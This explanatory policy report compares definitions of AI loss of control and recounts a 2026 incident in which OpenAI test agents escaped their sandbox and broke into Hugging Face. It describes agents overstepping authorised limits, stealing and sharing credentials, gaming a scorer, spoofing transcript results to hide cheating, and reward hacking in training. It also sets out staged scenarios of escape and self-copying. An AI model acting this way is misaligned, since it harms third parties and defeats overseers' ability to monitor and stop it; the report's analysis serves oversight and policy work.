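# Loss of control of advanced AI: the call for human control and the design of international early warning and emergency response

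## What does losing control of an AI system mean?

Policymakers use "loss of control" to describe situations in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This wording comes from *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. The worry dates back at least to 1872, when Samuel Butler wrote about machines displacing people in his novel *Erewhon*. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener also raised it in the early days of computing.

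In 2025, California passed Senate Bill 53, which lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that AI developers must identify and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, treats it as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Since then, officials have had to say whether a real event counts as loss of control.

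### Frontier models, agents and misalignment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as explaining a tax letter, translating a recipe and finding the mistake in a spreadsheet. Only a few companies build frontier models. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes the UN Panel's preliminary finding that most countries lack the expertise to assess these models or to take a meaningful part in governing them.

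An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using tools, with little human direction. A chatbot asked about a broken boiler will draft a letter to the landlord, while an agent can find the lease in the tenant's mailbox, send the letter, and write again a week later if no answer comes. This difference matters for safety because an agent's errors can have consequences beyond a single conversation, as The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* points out.

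Misalignment means that an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with the intentions of the people responsible for it or the limits they set. For example, a shop might tell an agent to reduce the number of open complaints, and the agent might close them all unanswered, which lowers the number without solving the customers' problems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call this goal misspecification, meaning that the stated goal doesn't accurately capture the intended one.

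They describe a second route, goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither case requires the machine to have feelings or a will. Bengio and colleagues describe the relevant abilities only in terms of a system's outputs and their effects.

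### Four definitions side by side

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared the wording of laws, expert statements and research papers and found no consensus on what loss of control means. It also found that definitions from older industries did not help. In aviation, the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in nuclear regulation it can mean that someone has lost a radioactive source.

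The UN Panel's definition of loss of control is the easiest to meet. Its three verbs are joined by "or", so failing at any one of them is enough. Operators who can switch a system off but cannot steer it have lost control of it. The definition also includes the word "reliably", so a stop button that works nine times in ten would not be enough to keep control. The system must be autonomous, but it need not cause any harm or lasting damage.

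Bengio and colleagues set the bar much higher. Their 2026 report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, reserves the term for general-purpose systems that operate "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A system that its operator can no longer control therefore does not count if an engineer down the corridor can still shut it down. The 2025 edition referred to "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether the term covered cases where regaining control was possible but extremely costly. The 2026 wording includes them.

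*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, includes consequences in its definition of loss of control. Human oversight must fail to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and the results must be unintended and potentially catastrophic. The word "potentially" makes this definition hard to apply, because somebody has to judge during an incident how bad it could become.

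*Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, defines loss of control as a model diverging from its authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the study behind that interview, treats the loss as gradual, so its warning levels begin well before the definition is met, with behaviour that researchers have seen only in the laboratory.

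| Definition | Autonomy | Harm | Hard to reverse | Whose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Required | Not required | Not required | Humans in general |
| Bengio and colleagues | Implied | Not stated, but they focus on severe cases | Required | Anyone's |
| Somani and colleagues | Required | Potential catastrophe | Not required | Human oversight |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Not stated | Undesired outcomes | Not required | The operator's |

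The differences between these definitions affect which real incidents count as loss of control. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped a company's production database although its user had told it to change nothing. The EU code refers to humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is close to the UN Panel's wording, and the deletion arguably meets that test. It does not qualify under the Safety Report's 2025 wording, because the user regained control without difficulty, or under the 2026 wording.

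Some definitions are even broader. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include any system that deviates from rules its operators have set. At the broadest end, *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, technically counts a chatbot bypassing one of its own guardrails as loss of control.

### The three conditions

The UN Panel also identifies three conditions that lead to loss of control. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, lists them as a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it, and holds that all three were present in the OpenAI case. Nearly the same three factors appear in the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation. The list is still useful to governments because they have much more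 power over some of the conditions than others.

Governments have the least power over an AI system's goals. Bengio and colleagues call alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, an open scientific problem, and no law can guarantee a solution. Governments can fund the research and require companies to look for misalignment and disclose what they find, but they cannot count on better models to fix it. Improved planning and problem-solving can strengthen unwanted behaviour because a more able system pursues a bad objective more effectively, according to the Panel, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

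Governments can at least measure capability. Bengio and colleagues list the abilities that matter, among them long-range planning, deception, evading oversight, and copying itself to new computers, in the case of an AI system. An AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can check for these abilities before release. A government can also set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers a predetermined response when a model reaches it.

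The method has two weaknesses. Experts disagree about which combination of abilities is dangerous, and models now regularly recognise that they are being tested, so a good result may be weak evidence of how they behave in use. Judgements also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause loss of control, but by July that looked dated.

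Governments have their most direct power over the environment an AI system operates in. Bengio and colleagues describe that environment by how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot can't rent new servers, but the same model could if it had a cloud account. Regulators already decide who may access a power grid or a payment system, and they could apply the same rules to AI agents.

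Stix and colleagues advise starting here because researchers still understand too little about how the other two conditions, a model's capabilities and propensities, contribute to loss of control. Their main tool is the security principle of least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions its task needs. But tight limits also make agents less useful, and competition pushes companies to loosen them.

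However, a capable enough agent can widen the access its environment gives it. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the OpenAI agents got past network restrictions the company had put in place. A regulator who checks only an agent's formal permissions will therefore miss part of the risk.

### Misuse, malfunction and weapons

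In misuse, a person gives a harmful order and the system carries it out, so the system is still under human control, but the wrong person controls it. Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, a legal advisory for companies, notes that criminals already instruct AI to break into computers, whereas in the summer's OpenAI case no malicious person appears to have started the intrusion and nobody directed it step by step. Police can arrest a hacker and a company can close a hacker's account, but neither measure works against an agent that nobody told to attack. Misuse and loss of control can overlap, since somebody could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape control.

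Ordinary failure is hard to distinguish from misalignment. A conventional AI system gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, misreads the request or makes a random mistake. These errors do not serve a common goal, and engineers can often repair the particular fault. The UN Panel's brief, as Common Dreams quotes it, reserves the term misalignment for a capable system whose actions "consistently work together" towards a goal that conflicts with the user's.

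Stix and colleagues include what they call pure malfunctions among the possible triggers of loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes accidental cases in which many agents, none of them hostile, interact too fast for people to intervene. Misalignment is therefore one cause of loss of control, not part of its definition. Bengio and colleagues leave aside a slower kind, which they call passive, in which people hand so many decisions to AI that they can no longer do without it.

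Loss of control means that people can no longer keep an AI system within its limits, whatever its purpose. This differs from the older debate on weapons. Since 2014, governments have discussed in Geneva whether a machine may select and attack a target without a human decision, and such a machine may be working exactly as its designers intended. The UN Panel's mandate excludes military AI.

Both debates are concerned with whether people can switch an AI system off. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on defence, reports that 47 states had endorsed a US-led declaration on military AI by November 2023. They committed to safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Human control in this sense means that accountable people can direct, limit and stop an AI system soon enough to make a difference.

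### A logistics agent that does not stop

The same article describes a hypothetical case that is a good test of the definitions. A military logistics system redirects shipments, and its operator suspends its authority after finding that the underlying data are unreliable. The main screen confirms the suspension, but a second software agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely.

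The UN Panel's definition covers this case, because the operator ordered the system to stop and part of it did not, which is a failure to stop it reliably. The definition applies even if the agent did not mean to disobey and no lorry went to the wrong depot. It is slightly less certain that the EU code covers the case, because the code refers to shutting down "a model", and the operator might still have been able to do that while the delegated process kept running.

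Under IST's definition, whether control has been lost depends on timing. The agent has plainly gone beyond its authorised constraints, but if the operator finds and blocks the second service while the shipments can still be recalled, the outcome is still preventable and control has narrowly held. Once the deadline passes, control has failed.

Under RAND's definition, whether an AI agent misdirecting a shipment counts as loss of control depends on the cargo. Misdirected office furniture is only a nuisance, but misdirected blood supplies for a field hospital could be a catastrophe. The case would then count, provided the agent runs on general-purpose AI rather than being a narrow routing program.

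The Safety Report's definition excludes this case because an administrator can presumably disconnect the separate service, so the agent is still under someone's control. The case would qualify if, for example, the agent's orders ran through the whole supply network and could be ended only by shutting that network down in the middle of a campaign. Regaining control would then be possible but extremely costly.

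The article's test resembles the UN Panel's but adds a time limit. Control has failed when accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope within the time the mission requires. The article also separates three findings an investigator might make. Evidence that the system exceeded its authority shows a boundary violation, and evidence that nobody could contain it in time shows a failure of control. If the evidence is missing or unreliable, control is unverified.

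None of the four definitions covers the third finding, yet it describes exactly the operator's position in the first minutes, when the screen shows a confirmation but orders are still going out. The author would put the burden of proof on whoever wants the system to keep running, and would cut its permissions until the evidence is available. That seems the right default for dangerous work, though an organisation that followed it everywhere would interrupt many systems that were working properly.

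### When to raise the alarm, and who acts

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November 2026 that significant loss of control events were already happening. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* presents his remark alongside the UN Panel's definition, which supports it. Under the Safety Report's definition, Russell is wrong because OpenAI regained control. People using the two definitions could agree on all the facts of the case and still disagree about whether to sound an alarm.

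With a low bar for what counts as loss of control, officials hear of trouble early, but Stix and colleagues warn of "crying wolf", where enough false alarms lead people to dismiss the whole risk as speculation. A high bar that counts an event only when recovery is extremely costly gives no early warning. Gruetzemacher adopts the Safety Report's definition for the narrower purpose of planning responses to catastrophes. Governments might then have to shut down networks or power supplies, and a strict test suits such powers. The UN Panel's or IST's wording is better for warnings, and a government could reasonably use a different definition for each task if it makes clear which one it is using. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a shared definition and on criteria for detecting a case, because the definition would not help a duty officer much without the criteria.

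The definition also affects who has to act first. Under IST's definition, it is the operator, normally the company running the system. Under the Safety Report's, a case qualifies only when no ordinary operator can easily fix it, so governments have to act first.

Some critics think this vocabulary helps companies avoid responsibility. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators who study the model's behaviour but neglect the environment and decisions of its managers risk giving the company a defence. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* similarly argues that the OpenAI agents had no goals of their own and broke out to carry out their assigned task, so responsibility stays with the people who set it. The UN Panel's brief disagrees, stating that the agents pursued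 a goal, cheating, that no developer had assigned. None of the four definitions depends on which account is right. An agent that breaks out because it is too obedient is as hard to stop as any other, and the company that ran it is just as answerable.

The classification of an incident can also change during an investigation. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem and only later as the work of misaligned models. Under a rule that applied only to misalignment, the reporting deadline would have started late. A legal exemption can also override any definition. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duties of the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing done before a product reaches the market.

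## What happened when AI agents got out of their test environments in 2026?

Several groups of AI agents got out of their test environments in 2026, and the OpenAI case is the best documented. OpenAI published a technical account on 26 August. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day. The UN Panel's September brief drew on both.

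OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, without a direct internet connection, but they could download the software they needed from an internal package store that many tests shared. According to OpenAI, the agents got out mainly through that store.

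METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with reduced safeguards.

### The warnings before July

On 20 April an agent wrote a file to the package store, the earliest such trace that OpenAI has confirmed. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents behind links it could not open, a task OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. The agent tried to break through the package store to the internet, failed, and left a file behind. The first message from one agent to others dates from 12 May.

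On 12 May another agent lacked a file it needed and left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a weakness in the store to reach the internet. Around that time an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and going online without permission. OpenAI reports no action in response, and the public heard nothing for another eight weeks.

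On 26 June, agents gave themselves administrator rights over the package store. A security monitor flagged suspicious activity in the research network the next day, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents then sent the store so much traffic that it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account with lasting access, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software, and brought a clean copy online. The leaders of incident detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had identified it on 27 June. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

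### The break-in, 8 to 13 July

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within two days of the rebuild, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. That evening they built a new message board. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks, because developers publish models, datasets and test solutions there.

On 10 July an agent found 14 login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board. The next day agents used such credentials together with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to read confidential files and then, shortly after 16:00 UTC, to run their own commands on one of its servers. OpenAI reports that the agents went from access to that one server to administrator-level access in several parts of the network in under 13 hours.

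By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging. The agents also stored material in an account belonging to a user of a third company, which OpenAI does not name, and took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud provider Modal. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the loss as a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no sign of tampering with public models.

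OpenAI had not noticed the break-in, so it did not deliberately stop it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them but could not find out which. Hugging Face, which had detected the intruder by itself, locked the remaining agents out on 13 July and had Modal close off the hijacked application, which ended the attack.

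### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and described it as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but did not know whose system it was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's security monitor flagged unusual account activity in the package store at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Agents had recovered keys left over from the earlier activity and regained administrator access. During the afternoon they read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own cloud systems. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert.

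The connection came to light on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face added that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, blocked the test from running and cut most of the research environment's outside connections. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

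By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all use of the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running. In describing its response, OpenAI mentioned outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, the AI safety group Redwood Research and the affected companies, but no government body.

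OpenAI staff revealed at the Black Hat security conference that the activity went back to May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In its full account, published on 26 August, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

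OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans. But the company adjusted the system after studying this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the system would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

### Which safeguards failed

The incident "exposed failures in several layers at once", according to the UN Panel's brief, as quoted by Common Dreams. The brief lists network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

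The isolation was incomplete because each sandbox was closed to the internet but could reach a shared service that had an outside connection. Agents could also communicate through that service, although OpenAI had meant to keep their runs separate. This was easier because OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the package store, and at first that login was all they needed to run the message board.

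Monitoring failed even though the evidence was easy to read. A model of this kind writes out its reasoning in text, called a chain of thought, before it acts. OpenAI had been checking that text mainly when its staff used models for coding, and much less in research and testing. The response also failed at least twice, in late May and on 27 June, when people saw the unauthorised activity but the tests carried on. OpenAI had no rules telling staff which model behaviour they had to escalate, and it is now writing them.

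OpenAI argues that its public products have protections the test lacked. In an experiment after the incident, agents with the normal ChatGPT set-up and instructions were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is reassuring for customers, but much less so for anyone worried about the most capable models. Companies test those models before release and have to remove some protections to find out what they can do, so the test environment needs containment strong enough to make up for the missing protections.

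The design of the test also pushed agents towards cheating. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to look for a way round it.

Training had already rewarded such behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received full credit, so the training process made similar shortcuts more likely. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that this kind of cheating had become more common during training. The company still describes the incident as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of events. That is hard to accept in full,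 because the cheating was already increasing before the test began.

### What METR found in the agents' records

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of everything an agent did, including its reasoning. They focused on the period from 7 to 13 July and on seven agreed questions about what the agents did, why, and whether they hid it.

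About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. The researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant board activity. Most transcripts are missing a little of what the agent did, so the researchers believe the transcripts capture a bit over 90 per cent of that activity.

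The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. The board began when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. That agent later handed its notes to another with the same task and a far larger computing budget, which became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the work assignments. Agents set up mailboxes and rules for vetoing risky changes. On 13 July, after one agent impersonated another by mistake, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. These arrangements did not always work, and one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead.

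Some agents gave up their own chances of passing. Coordinators recruited agents whose budgets had nearly run out and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. Another agent told one of them to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it agreed.

The agents did all this because of a mistake. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But after reading a research paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that a second check would review their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

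The false belief also helps to explain the attack. OpenAI describes agents that looked for solutions online, while METR found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The two motives overlap, and the researchers did not check these classifications closely, so the accounts differ in emphasis.

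Agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. One refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent considered emailing a researcher for access to a private dataset, it first asked the board for consent, and ethical objections stopped the plan. These concerns had little effect on the attack as a whole.

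### How much did the agents hide?

METR's figure for concealment is about 7 per cent. In at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show a false result for a command. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, such as a harmless command that returned "SPOOFTEST" when it should have returned "REAL". The figure therefore measures how often agents tried out a tool for hiding their cheating, not how often they hid it.

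More agents showed interest in such tools than used them. At least 20 per cent showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and by a looser count about half did. The researchers expect the true share of altered transcripts to be somewhat above 7 per cent, and they cannot rule out having missed subtler changes.

OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, so it is unclear whether the two accounts are consistent. Both found that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, with little or no sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. The UN Panel's description of agents "going to extreme lengths to conceal the evidence" is a fair account of the agents' efforts, but it could leave readers thinking that they were hiding from the people in charge.

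### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose the dates that METR's report covered, which excluded the events of May and 19 July. The report also did not assess the quality of the company's safeguards or its response, so nobody outside the company and its advisers has published a check on the decision of 27 June. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes otherwise.

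The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

A more unusual weakness is that the researchers relied on AI agents for most of the analysis, because people could not read so much text in six days. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and once failed to spell out that an agent's action was malicious. The researchers found no case of deliberate lying but are not confident that they would have noticed one. The counts of agents and messages are fairly solid because the researchers could check them against the records, but the findings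 about motives deserve more caution.

### Other incidents

In the week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced three incidents in which its agents had left a test environment and gained unauthorised access to three companies, according to Interruptrr's *When AI escapes*. It also lists Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among the organisations that reported rogue agents. METR cites an incident report by the Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

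According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had also documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against their users' or developers' intentions. 80,000 Hours, which considers loss of control the world's most pressing problem, notes in *'Warning shots' for AI* that the other incidents did no significant damage either.

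OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, describes thousands of OpenAI agents taking over a German programming site and posting more than 18,000 messages there. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD does not present it as its official view, so the entry is harder to assess than the other reports and justifies little more than looking into the case.

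These cases vary widely in seriousness, and most of the evidence comes from companies that chose what to publish, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents escape. The cases do show that the problem extends beyond a single company, model or badly built sandbox.

### Misalignment or negligence?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel is more worried that today's training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. It doubts that safeguards designed today will still work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

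The Panel argues that stopping these agents is no assurance that people could stop more capable ones. How the main attack ended supports this argument, since it ended through the victim's defences and an unexplained shutdown. The Panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the system did what its makers had built it to do. They say OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They see this as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve agents. They argue that by treating it as a new technical problem, the Panel moves blame from the company to the model and looks for a technical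 fix, when corporate liability already gives governments enough reason to act. They also object to the Panel's own lack of transparency.

Security specialists had similar complaints about OpenAI. Recorded Future published *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. An outside researcher told Scientific American that the test was "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored", and another thought OpenAI should have completely isolated it from the outside world.

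The Panel's brief already contains part of the objection. It lists the company's failures and states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and access. Tucker and colleagues quote this passage and reply that the brief does not keep to it. Elsewhere, the brief describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the good of the group. They are right that this language suggests more than the evidence can show, because a chain of thought is text that a model produced and may not reveal why the model acted.

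The main findings do not depend on knowing what the agents were thinking, because their actions show that they shared stolen credentials, altered records and ruined their own tasks to help others. The claim that the system worked as its makers built it also needs qualifying. The agents' instructions were to use only the intended flaw, so OpenAI had not asked for the break-in, but it had chosen to reward similar behaviour in training.

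The Panel gives only a partial answer on liability. In its brief, it calls civil liability an established way of making those responsible pay some of the costs, and discusses how insurers could encourage care. It also lists difficulties, including proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one company to cover. It makes no recommendation on liability or anything else, because its mandate is to inform governments without prescribing policy. The critics can still fairly complain that the brief spends far more space on alignment.

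Each side can find some support in the OpenAI case. A court could treat the shared login and the advice of 27 June as ordinary questions of reasonable care. Causation would be harder to settle because the break-in also relied on unknown flaws in another company's software, weaknesses at Hugging Face and credentials that users had left in public.

Both sides accept that the agents entered another company's systems, that the sandbox and the oversight were inadequate, and that the company's choices created the conditions for this. Neither claims to know how likely a catastrophe is. They disagree about whether the agents' behaviour would still be a problem after a company had fixed its security.

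The failed attempt of 8 May suggests that it would. An agent with an ordinary spreadsheet task tried to break out, but the barrier held. Nobody was harmed, so nobody had a legal claim, and liability alone would have given OpenAI little reason to investigate further. Yet the attempt already showed the behaviour that reached Hugging Face two months later.

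## Which loss-of-control scenarios do governments face, and how likely are they?

The incidents of 2026 did limited damage, but governments also have to plan for far more damaging events. These scenarios differ in how severe they could become and how they would begin. The two main scientific assessments, the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN Panel's preliminary report, discuss the risk at length, but neither quantifies it.

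### A scale of severity

The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues at the research group Apollo Research, sorts loss of control into three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and containing it is possible but difficult and perhaps very costly. Strict loss of control is permanent and has the most severe consequences possible, such as human extinction.

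An event's place on the scale depends on its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Stix and colleagues use economic cost as a proxy for both, and put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. That figure is the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 US government risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national event, adjusted for inflation.

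Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* reports that an Australian man used an AI agent this year to get into a full Pilates class, and that the agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's place. This incident was a deviation, and the OpenAI break-in probably was too, since the known losses were some internal datasets and credentials. A bounded event might be a blackout across several regions that engineers could end only by shutting down other systems people depend on.

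To build the scale, Stix and colleagues read 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 had enough detail for a cost estimate. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, and the others include engineered pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure. The cheapest would cost about $30 billion, so none of them describes a deviation, or a disaster costing a few billion dollars, which is probably the first serious case a government would face.

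The scale is weak for emergency planning because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. Their chart therefore cannot distinguish an event that does little damage but is very hard to stop from a costly one that ends within an hour. An AI system that had copied itself to servers in ten countries and done nothing else would look minor. The $1.4 billion threshold is also a US figure, and a small country would face a national emergency well below it.

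The three degrees still help governments divide the work. A company and its regulator can usually deal with a deviation, while a bounded event may need emergency powers. Nobody can recover from a strict loss of control, so every measure against it has to work before it happens.

### A sudden breakout

In the best-known scenario, an AI system escapes its developer's control and resists attempts to stop it. Bengio and colleagues think this would take several advanced abilities used together, over a long period and in the real world. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break the route to catastrophe into stages and argue that each needs its own evidence. Proof that a system can escape does not show that it could spread, or that nobody could stop it. A breakout would go through roughly these stages:

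| Stage | What a government would see | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A system develops an unwanted goal and the skill to hide it | Test results, which the system may have distorted | Require outside testing and tighter limits on access |
| It gets out of its environment | An alert from the developer or, more likely, from a victim | Make the developer stop it and warn others at risk |
| It obtains computing power and copies itself | Odd cloud accounts, stolen logins, similar activity in several countries | Get cloud companies and other governments to close it down |
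| It disrupts services or the people trying to stop it | Outages and failed shutdowns | Disconnect networks, at a high price |
| Every attempt to stop it fails | Damage that keeps spreading | Protect people and whatever recovery would need |

The second stage has already happened, and in July the victim noticed before the developer did. Evidence on the third stage is mixed. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, two models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other tasks needed to copy themselves. Bengio and colleagues add that models could not reliably pass cloud providers' identity checks. In one laboratory study, however, a model copied what it treated as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server.

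Identity checks now look like a weaker barrier. According to Anadolu, the Institute disclosed in August that Anthropic's Mythos model had used fake accounts imitating real people to get into a service. The last two stages remain hypothetical. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and could adapt to some disasters, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

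*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the possibility that people could also skip the early stages by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system. Bengio and colleagues suggest that some might do so out of malice, and others because they feel attached to AI systems and think it wrong to restrict them. If the developer has already published the model's weights, a government cannot recall them and can only pursue the copies that cause trouble.

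### A slow handover of decisions

AI could also end up in charge without escaping, through a slow loss of control that Bengio and colleagues call passive. Sienicki and Sienicki describe three stages in which people transfer important authority to AI, then lose meaningful influence over the results, and finally lose any realistic way of regaining that influence.

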